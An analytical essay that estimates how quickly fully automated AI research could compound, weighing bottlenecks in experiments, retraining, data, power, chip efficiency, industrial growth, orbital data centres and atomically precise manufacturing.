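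Davidson gives several reasons to distrust estimates from factories. Economists usually measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to 1, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise around an abundant input. Fast-thinking AI workers might do that in days or weeks. The factory data also only cover adding more workers, whereas AI workers would get smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone on a research staff were as good as its best member instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. These are good reasons to give the factory estimates little weight, though they don't establish the elasticity for AI research.

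Davidson's argument about smaller experiments is more important, because in it he denies that the number of experiments is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both research inputs grow. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms don't help if experiments must keep pace with the frontier, because the gain applies equally to the experiments and to the large training runs. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the developer's compute. He adds that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

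*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, describes a test of whether improvements show up at small scale. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab and his team added well-known improvements to a network with 165 million weights. Three improvements that work at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Improvements that depend on scale have delivered gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to them. One of these is multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew.

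Josephson accepts that progress has continued with fewer frontier-scale experiments, but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top chips. He says these experiments are large enough to show which ideas will work at full scale. This partly supports Davidson, because they are still far smaller than a full training run. But it also means nobody has shown that much smaller experiments are enough.

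Almost all of the scale-dependent gain that Josephson found came from the Transformer and its descendants, so the pattern is based on very few discoveries. His tests also left out post-training, which often uses smaller models. The Transformer may also support Davidson's case more than it first appears, because Gundlach and colleagues could detect its growing advantage with networks of at most 29 million weights, by comparing several sizes and extending the trend. But they already knew which design had won. An AI developer would have to pick the winner from thousands of candidates, most of which would look equally unremarkable at small scale.

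Davidson also expects abundant AI thinking to improve the choice of experiments. AI workers could have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing ones early. After talking to AI researchers about this, he judged a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and a ceiling below 30 times somewhat implausible. He bases his most likely range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, on these judgments.

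*TasteVal* (October 2026), the nearest thing to a direct test, compares the experimental judgement of AI systems with that of human experts. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 5 worked on the tasks at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, it could not sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its score, a "compute multiplier", rose with the number of tokens it wrote, so extra thinking does improve AI research on these tasks. We can't infer the elasticity from this, though, because even with strict complements, extra thinking helps as long as thinking is the scarcer input. If experiments were the scarcer input, the score would stop rising, but four settings of one model are too few to find that point.

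Davidson's last argument is that the formula treats progress as limited by its weakest part, whereas AI developers need only one route to work. If the need for large experiments slows work on new network designs, AI workers could turn to better data or better software around the model. This could plausibly work for a while. But some of those routes, such as writing faster chip code, offer only limited gains, and a developer that falls back on its second-best route has still slowed down.

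Overall, he puts the chance of gaining at least 5 OOMs in under a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. He also argues that whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference early in an explosion, but the imagined developer's figures suggest otherwise. When σ is 1, a thousandfold increase in thinking gives the eightfold initial speed-up assumed earlier, once the growth equation allows for duplicated work. The table below changes only σ and keeps experimental compute fixed. As before, eight doublings of software count as one OOM.

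| Elasticity σ | Initial speed-up | Software gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 32 times | 10 OOMs |
| 1 | 8 times | 4.4 OOMs |
| 0.91 | 5.6 times | 1.7 OOMs |
| 0.83 | 4 times | 1.2 OOMs |
| 0.71 | 2.6 times | 0.8 OOMs |
| 0 | none | 0.4 OOMs |

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 only halves the initial speed-up, but the loss compounds because each doubling of software takes longer than the one before. At σ = 0.71, progress returns to its old pace after about six doublings. The middle of Davidson's range, 0.91, gives about 2 orders of magnitude in the first year, which seems a reasonable central value. It would be too low if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as he argues, and too high if useful experiments must grow with frontier models.

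### Waiting for training runs

Even with enough experiments, a developer must train a new model to benefit from many of its discoveries. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates the resulting delay in two ways. The first assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which the developer can achieve by using a sixth doubling to train an equally good model on half the compute. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. In a very fast explosion, where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the developer needs two.

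The second estimate is a simple simulation that starts with a training run of 100 days and spends half the compute on retraining. The explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, 16 months instead of 5 in one typical case. With a first run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long. The two estimates differ because the first assumes that developers will have shortened their training runs before full automation, while the simulation assumes that full automation takes them by surprise. Both assume that a developer can shorten a run by spreading it over more chips, which may not always work.

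The one-gigawatt developer is closer to the slow case. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would take 232 days on half of its data centre. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut this to 23 days, but would use up one of the two orders of magnitude the developer expects to gain in the first year. Improvements in post-training, or in how efficiently a model runs, don't need a new training run and would reduce the delay. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

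### Running out of data

Training also needs data, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. This would limit an intelligence explosion less than it would limit current progress, because more efficient software needs less data as well as less compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, instead examines whether the quality and coverage of data could be the bottleneck.

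Developers have so far improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know. They filter the web for good writing, pay experts to record their work and build exercises from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking about each problem for much longer, which takes compute. Davidson concedes that a large part of the measured progress in algorithms may be progress in data. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text contributed more than better recipes, which supports this possibility.

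AI might also be worse at using its own discoveries than at using methods it learned from people. Current AI learns a technique such as the Transformer from millions of articles, answers and programs that people have written about it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet. The AI could write its own explanations, but a few papers would not be enough for a system that needs so many examples.

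Forethought argues that such problems slow each step, but that each step would still be shorter than the last. Two successive steps that would have taken 4 months and 1 month might instead take 6 months and 1.5 months. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. The arithmetic is right if every step slows by the same factor. But making good data could become harder with each step above human level, and then the slowdown would grow and might cancel the acceleration.

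A shortage of data matters least where a computer can check the answer, because AI can then learn from its own attempts. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news publication Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing games. Computers can also check some of the work in AI research, but biology often depends on slower and noisier feedback from the real world.

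Davidson thinks that an explosion would produce a learning method that needs as little data as the human brain and would work in other fields too. A learning method can generalise even if the networks it trains don't, and people who object that AI generalises badly often confuse the two. AlphaZero's method learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from, and he guesses that it could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That requires companies to share their data, which many now refuse to do. AI also can't learn from recordings how to do work that nobody has done, such as building a replicator.

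For the imagined developer, retraining could make the gain take up to three times as long, and data problems could make it take up to twice as long. The retraining figure, however, comes from faster explosions than the central case here.

| The developer's software loop with scarce compute and data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First-year gain if only experiments are scarce | 2 OOMs | 0.4 to 10 OOMs |
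| Effective compute after that gain, relative to software at full automation | 10^23 FLOP/s | 10^21 to 10^31 FLOP/s |
| Time the gain takes with retraining and data problems | 2 years | 1 to 6 years |

### What a laboratory could measure

Theory alone won't show whether experiments are the bottleneck, and some of the newest models leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only AI replacing human thinking and leaves experimental compute to later work. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. To reduce the cost, they suggest using AI workers instead of human teams or, cheaper still, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or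 both.

Doubling an input would reveal very little, however. With equal weights, twice as much thinking multiplies the research input by 1.38 if σ is 0.71, by 1.41 if σ is 1 and by 1.47 if σ is 2.58. No survey of managers could detect such differences, and a trial with a few dozen teams probably couldn't either. With a hundred times as much thinking, the multipliers are 4, 10 and 35. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can let AI workers write a hundred times as many tokens for each experiment while holding the compute for experiments fixed.

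The laboratory would also have to check whether the improvements still work at larger scale. It could develop them with a ten-thousandth of the compute of its next big training run, predict how much each should help, and compare the predictions with results at a hundredth of that run's compute and then at full scale. Outsiders can't do the last step because it requires a frontier training run, but a laboratory already planning one could do it at little extra cost. If small experiments predicted the large results well, and kept doing so as models grew, the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis with strict complements would be much less convincing. If the best improvements looked worthless at small scale, the laboratory would need more computers to keep accelerating.

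## Estimating how fast ordinary industry could add computers

A laboratory that needs more computers has to buy them from an industry that is already growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Part of that growth comes from better chips, whose energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The electrical power that new chips draw has therefore grown about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). A forecast that starts from the 2.5-fold figure and then adds an allowance for better chips counts the improvement twice.

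The largest data centres are growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first from November, with computers that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Ten more doublings at that pace would raise the record from about one gigawatt to about 1,000 gigawatts in a little over eight years.

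A thousand gigawatts is about twice the average electricity use of the United States, and official forecasts for AI are far lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that electricity use grew by 50% in AI data centres in 2025, compared with 17% in all data centres. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the IEA projects that AI will use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 53 gigawatts worldwide. The IEA also expects the largest cloud companies to raise their investment by about 75% in 2026, from $400 billion to $700 billion.

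Some parts of a data centre take much longer to supply than others. xAI set up its first Colossus site in 122 days by converting an existing factory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. TSMC's first Arizona chip factory took more than three years from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

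For some time, AI can get around these delays by taking electricity and chip-making capacity from other users. The research firm Gartner forecasts that data centres of all kinds will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*). That is under 2% of the world's electricity, but after six more doublings data centres would need all of it. From then on, the number of computers could grow only as fast as the industry that powers and builds them.

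### Better chips for the same power

Chips that do more with each joule would give the developer more compute without a new power plant. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far this can go for CMOS, the technology of nearly all current processors. A CMOS chip computes with transistors, tiny electrical switches. Each one needs a minimum of energy to switch reliably, and the chip must also charge the wires between them. The energy of one operation is then

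E = QN + CLNV²

Q is the energy of one switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch, each with one wire to charge. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre takes per volt), L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues also checked the current that leaks through idle transistors and found they could ignore it.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range. For an operation on four-bit numbers, N runs from 30 to 3,000 and V from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a log scale, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation, which allows roughly 10^16 operations per joule. When they drew the values at random many times, they got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15, because either the switches or the wires often used much more energy than the other.

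NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a sixteen-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's figure. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a limit of 40 or 1,000 times the H100's figure would also be plausible.

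Newer chips have achieved little of this potential gain. The GB200 racks in the developer's data centre perform about 1.5 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule, hardly more than the H100. The remaining gain is larger at lower precision, because halving the number of bits only doubles the speed of real chips but quadruples the theoretical limit. It is about 400-fold for eight-bit operations and about 800-fold for four-bit operations. Davidson and colleagues kept the figure of 200 in 2025, and it is still a sensible central value, though a cautious one for AI.

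The estimate leaves out optical wires, analogue circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers energy that ordinary switches turn into heat. Any of these might allow further gains, since the Landauer limit, the physical minimum energy for ordinary computing, is much lower. At the present improvement rate of 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

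AI could shorten that by doing the design work. Forethought estimates that each past doubling of research on computing hardware produced roughly five doublings of performance per dollar, so having many AIs designing chips could have a large effect. They could lay out circuits and test them in simulation very quickly. But a wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips, takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced factory, so even a design team that thinks a hundred times faster would have to wait for its test chips. Better designs also don't shorten the months it takes to refit a factory or the years it takes to build another.

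### AI directing human workers

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI could speed up industry as a whole. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to replace the workers and build more robot factories, and finally molecular machines to take over.

An AI system could watch through a camera and talk an untrained person through a skilled job, and people who had lost office jobs could move to factories and building sites. Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

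Data on existing factories suggest that better direction alone would raise output by much less than tenfold. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on growth in an automated economy, uses official statistics on how productivity varies within an industry. A plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. Only about a third of the variation comes from things that AI could supply, such as good management, so the average plant would gain about 12%. Running every plant around the clock, as in a war, might add another 40%. Together these gains would multiply output by about 1.6. A tenfold rise would need a further factor of six from new machines and methods, which might be possible after years of heavy investment.

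### Robot factories that build robot factories

Today, a second factory is of little use without a second workforce. If robots do all the work, industry can build its own workers along with its machines, and so can keep doubling. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present-day physical technology, it would at first double about once a year.

One estimate of the doubling time starts from the capital-output ratio, which is the value of all buildings and machines divided by the value of a year's production. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts American fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion, and the economy produced about $20 trillion in 2017, the year of the paper's main data, so the ratio is about 2.5. If all of that output went into new capital, and the new capital began producing at once, the stock would double in 2.5 × ln 2, or about 1.7 years, ignoring wear. Industry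 alone should double faster, because much of the $50 trillion is housing and offices.

The other estimate uses the time a robot needs to earn back its cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines a $30,000 robot that does the work of people who cost $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost more than $30,000, and at $200,000 the payback time would be nine months.

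This payback time differs from a doubling time, though the two are easy to confuse. The payback calculation assumes the robot earns human wages, which would collapse once robots were plentiful, and building a copy takes steel, electricity and a factory as well as labour. A forecast that includes the price of the robot but not the price of the factory around it probably uses the payback time as a doubling time.

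Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, avoids the problem by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Other tables show what equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. From both sets of tables, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if all labour were automated and there were no other new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the calculation one assumption at a time.

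| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time with wartime shifts | Doubling time with no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and industry reinvests everything | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to start producing, new buildings 6 months | 14 months | 9 months |
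| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The cost of robots and data centres has little effect on the doubling time, because they make up only about 2% of the fastest-growing economy's output. If they cost ten times as much, the second row's doubling time with wartime shifts would rise only from 11 months to 18. Energy matters more, since replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries at the prices expected for 2030 would also raise that doubling time to about 18 months.

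Some work might resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it is something like repairing the machines in a chip factory.

The economy could not start at full speed, because it makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. If investors put a fraction f of national output into an automated sector that grows at a rate g, the sector matches the rest of the economy after (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f) years, where k is the capital-output ratio. This takes about five years if f is 13%, roughly the share that the United States now invests in physical capital, and about twelve if f is 0.1%. Such a large cut in investment adds only seven years because f is inside the logarithm.

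In a more detailed simulation of 71 industries, electricity output doubles after about four years and again after another two. It grows slowly at first because the industry is already large and power plants require a lot of capital. Data centres depend on electricity more than most factories do, so the slow start would affect them directly.

Binder's estimate is the best available for industry in general, but it is less reliable for computers. His fastest-growing economy consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals, with data centres at 0.5% of output. An economy growing mainly to add computers would need a much larger share of chip factories, which are among the slowest things to build, so it would probably double more slowly.

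### Learning curves and construction times

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to get faster, because industries improve as they produce more. On a learning curve, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% per doubling. If each doubling of industry reduced the capital needed for a given output by 20%, and the first took a year, the second would take 0.8 years and the tenth about seven weeks. All ten would take 4.5 years instead of ten. If each doubling reduced the capital needed by only 10%, they would take 6.5 years.

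Past learning curves are weak evidence that industry would copy itself faster with experience, because they measure cost, which companies often cut by replacing workers with machines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast American industry could have copied itself in different years if labour had been free. That rate more than halved over seven decades, even as industry gained experience, because industry came to need more capital for the same output.

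An automated economy could reverse this by going back to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. It could also do without offices and build equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, the post's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Its figures for cheaper equipment are partly an AI model's guesses rather than measurements, so the lower end of that range deserves less trust.

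Construction times limit growth even if machines become very productive. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average material in a six-month project sits idle for about three months. In an economy that doubles every three months, that delay halves the value of the investment. A one-year delay would divide it by 16, because the economy would double four times.

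If all capital is delayed by a time τ, the growth rate g satisfies g × e^(gτ) = a, where a is the growth rate without the delay. The next table compares a = 0.8 per year, which is close to Binder's figure for wartime shifts, with the case where capital is ten times as productive.

| Average wait | Doubling time at a = 0.8 | Doubling time at a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
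| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |

A doubling time of three months would therefore need capital about seven times as productive as in Binder's calculation even if the average wait were only three months, and 55 times as productive if the wait were a year. Learning curves that ignore waiting give shorter doubling times than real factories could achieve.

Some current delays are avoidable. Customers wait years for a large power transformer that takes about three months to make, and more transformer factories would clear the queue. Other delays come from the process itself. Concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure, and robots working around the clock would not speed this up. A new chip factory also has to reduce its share of faulty chips before it is much use.

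Smaller machinery might shorten the doubling time. An engineer who commented on the third post argued that most industrial processes run N times as fast in equipment N times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The engineer estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for equipment a fifth of the normal size. Nobody has tested this with a complete set of machines, but the same scaling is one reason people are interested in machines the size of molecules.

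### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to avoid the wait for land and grid connections by putting data centres into orbit, where some orbits have almost constant sunlight. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Its design study describes a cluster of 81 satellites carrying the company's own AI chips. Starcloud, a start-up that also sent one H100 chip into space in November 2025, plans a five-gigawatt station with solar and cooling panels about four kilometres on each side.

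SpaceX has the largest plans. In January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has described launching a million tonnes of them a year. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, that would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually.

Cooling is harder in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. An ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8. At 300 kelvin (27°C) it radiates 460 watts per square metre, or 920 from both sides of a panel. To shed its gigawatt, the imagined developer would need about 1.1 square kilometres of such panels, and somewhat more in practice because they also absorb heat from the Earth and the Sun. Panels at 60°C could be a third smaller.

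Solar panels that are 22% efficient would need about 3.3 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt. The cooling panels can be smaller than that, so heat doesn't rule out orbital data centres. But cooling adds weight, and something has to carry the heat from tightly packed chips to very large surfaces.

At Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne, one gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost about $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which is close to the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, or $2 billion at the $200 that Google's researchers hope for by the mid-2030s. The server prices in *The AI Industrial Explosion* imply that a gigawatt on the ground would cost about $35 billion for hardware, buildings and cooling. Cheap launches could make orbit competitive, but the satellites would need as many chips as computers on the ground and would be hard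 to repair. Even at 100 gigawatts a year, reaching 1,000 gigawatts would take ten years.

### From one gigawatt to a thousand

For the imagined developer, a thousandfold increase in power takes ten doublings. The last column of the table shows how long this would take if the first two doublings took four years and two years, as they do for electricity in the 71-industry simulation.

| Doubling time | Ten doublings | Ten doublings after a slow start |
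|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 22 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 14 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 8 years |

A single developer could avoid much of the slow start by outbidding other users for power and chips, as AI companies do now. It could not rely on outbidding alone, because it would end up using twice as much electricity as the United States does today. A doubling time of one year fits both the recent growth of data centres and Binder's results, while two years is more likely if people consume half of what the robots make. A doubling time of three months would require major improvements in both machinery and construction.

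| The developer's hardware from ordinary industry | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Time to multiply one gigawatt by 1,000 | 10 years | 2.5 to 20 years |
| Useful arithmetic at 1,000 gigawatts with today's chips | 10^24 FLOP/s | about a factor of 3 either way |
| Further gain from better conventional chips | 200 times | 40 to 1,000 times |
| Useful arithmetic at 1,000 gigawatts with the best conventional chips | 2 × 10^26 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP/s |

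Using the central estimates, industry needs ten years to add three orders of magnitude of compute through power alone, while the software loop might gain two orders of magnitude in about two years. If full automation of AI research came first, the developer's AI workers would have most of a decade to look for a faster way to build computers.

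## Judging whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible

Atomically precise manufacturing by machines the size of large molecules is the fastest way anyone has proposed to build computers. No known law of physics forbids such machines, but nobody has built one. Scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether they could work, for most of that time with very few relevant experiments. Some of the missing experiments appeared in 2025 and 2026.

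### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for this proposal. Researchers and companies soon applied it to almost anything with parts smaller than about 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of four or five atoms. Sunscreens, drug carriers and ordinary computer chips are all nanotechnology in this wider sense. The physicist Richard Jones, in *The future of nanotechnology*, calls the gradual improvement of such products "evolutionary" nanotechnology and Drexler's proposal "radical" nanotechnology.

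Product names blur the difference between placing individual molecules and controlling the size or thickness of a material. *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a machine that deposits extremely thin layers of more than 450 materials where a researcher wants them. It is useful for developing chips and sensors, but Drexler's proposal requires a machine that holds a molecule and joins it to a chosen atom, which this one doesn't do. In working papers for a roadmap, the Foresight Institute (2007), which Drexler co-founded, asks for a process that delivers specific atoms or molecules to a particular point and makes them bind as the designer intended. Forecasters who count every advance in nanotechnology as progress towards replicators usually cite products that control only the size or thickness of a material.

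### Drexler's design

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at every angle, so chemists get the product they want by choosing substances that react mostly in the right places. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical positioning to decide where chemical bonds form. A machine would hold a reactive molecule firmly, carry it to one spot on a workpiece and press it into place. The bond would form there because the molecule would touch nothing else on the way.

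A factory built on this principle would first pump selected molecules out of a liquid into a sealed vacuum and fix each one to a small tool. For much of the work, belts would then carry the tools past a stream of workpieces, with each station repeating a single operation. Programmable arms would do the jobs that vary. The machine parts would be made of diamond or similarly stiff materials, because flexible parts would wobble too much to hit the right atom.

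Larger machines would join the resulting blocks into bigger ones, a scheme known as convergent assembly. If each stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, 20 stages turn cubes 100 nanometres wide into a product 10 centimetres wide. The early stages work much faster than the later ones. If the time per stage doubles along with the width, passing through all 20 stages takes only about twice as long as passing through the last one.

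Drexler's early writing featured tiny, free-moving robots that copy themselves, but by 2003 he was describing a desktop factory that could make other factories. *Radical Abundance* (2013), his book for general readers, also presents the idea this way.

### Why small machines would be fast

A part of length L that moves at speed v crosses its own length v/L times a second. At one metre per second, an arm one metre long can make about one stroke a second, while an arm 100 nanometres long could make about ten million. Output per kilogram also rises as the arms shrink. If every length shrinks to a tenth, a kilogram contains a thousand times as many arms. Each carries a thousandth of the load but makes ten times as many strokes, so together they move ten times as much material per second.

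In letters published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler applied this rule to factories. He wrote that a factory with parts a million times smaller would be a million times as productive for its mass. He expected each device to carry out about a million reactions per second. *Nanosystems* estimates that assembling a one-kilogram object would take less than 10^4 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

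These two figures are consistent. Suppose an arm contains ten million atoms and adds one atom to the product in each operation. At a million operations per second, it takes ten seconds to add as many atoms as it contains. Even if arms made up only a thousandth of the factory's mass, the factory could produce its own mass in 10^4 seconds.

The geometry is sound, but the conclusion also assumes that small parts can move as fast as large ones without overheating, and that nearly every reaction works. Drexler's critics attacked both assumptions, starting with the reactions.

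### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a molecular assembler would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in its place, as quoted by the Foresight Institute. To steer a reaction, the assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction site, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, so too few fingers would fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger moving it and could not be released.

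Drexler answered in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water can't make silicon crystals, steel or copper. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work in a vacuum, where conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together. If one combination gave the wrong product, he said, engineers could change the molecules, their positions or the atoms around them. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but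 mostly not the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the better argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley made a much stronger argument when he said that only a short list of reactions would work. That was a claim about chemistry that theory alone could not refute, and in 2003 hardly any such reactions were known.

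### Bonds made by pushing

Scientists have moved single atoms since 1990, when researchers at IBM arranged xenon atoms on nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. Xenon atoms barely stick to nickel, so moving them required little chemistry. Later experimenters used the current to break strong bonds, such as those holding chosen hydrogen atoms to silicon. But nobody could reliably repeat a reaction driven by mechanical force without knowing how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged.

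In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, solved this by swapping the usual positions of the tip and the sample. Their moving probe is a silicon chip with a flat, clean end, and the surface beneath it carries scattered upright molecules. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the end of the chip, and can also react with the chip at a chosen atom. The chip then moves to a fresh molecule. With the voltage at zero, so that only mechanical motion drove the reaction, a molecule removed the intended hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

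Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same method to add atoms. Their tool molecule is a small cage, mostly of carbon, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms. They strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive site. The chip moves toward the tool in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond forms, then pulls away. If the bond to the germanium breaks, the carbon pair stays on the chip. They placed nine pairs in an X, and also attached new pairs on top of pairs already placed to make chains of four carbon atoms.

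Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the carbon tool on bare silicon in a companion study, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. The tool left its carbon pair only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then built a similar tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. The carbon atom holds the carbon pair more tightly, and this tool removed a silicon atom every time.

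| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

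These results count against Smalley's claim that simple mechanical motion can't control a reaction. Preparing the site raised the success rate from 54% to 93%, and redesigning the tool changed which reaction occurred, much as Drexler had said. But the list still consists of only a few reactions on one face of a silicon crystal, and a replicator would need to make every part of itself.

The error rates are also far too high for a machine. The last four carbon-adding steps in the table form one sequence, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70%. At 93% per step, a structure that takes 100 steps would come out right about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 163 successes without a failure are compatible with a true error rate of almost 2%. A machine with a million atoms needs either far fewer errors or a way to find and repair them. Blue and colleagues corrected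 one mistake by removing a stray silicon atom, but they first had to recognise the atom in an image.

Speed is a bigger problem. The microscope takes a new image after every small approach, so one transfer might take ten minutes. Drexler's devices would be 600 million times as fast. A microscope placing two carbon atoms every ten minutes would need about 5 × 10^17 years to place a gram. AI might reduce the time people spend operating such instruments. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. But the instrument would still place only a few atoms at a time.

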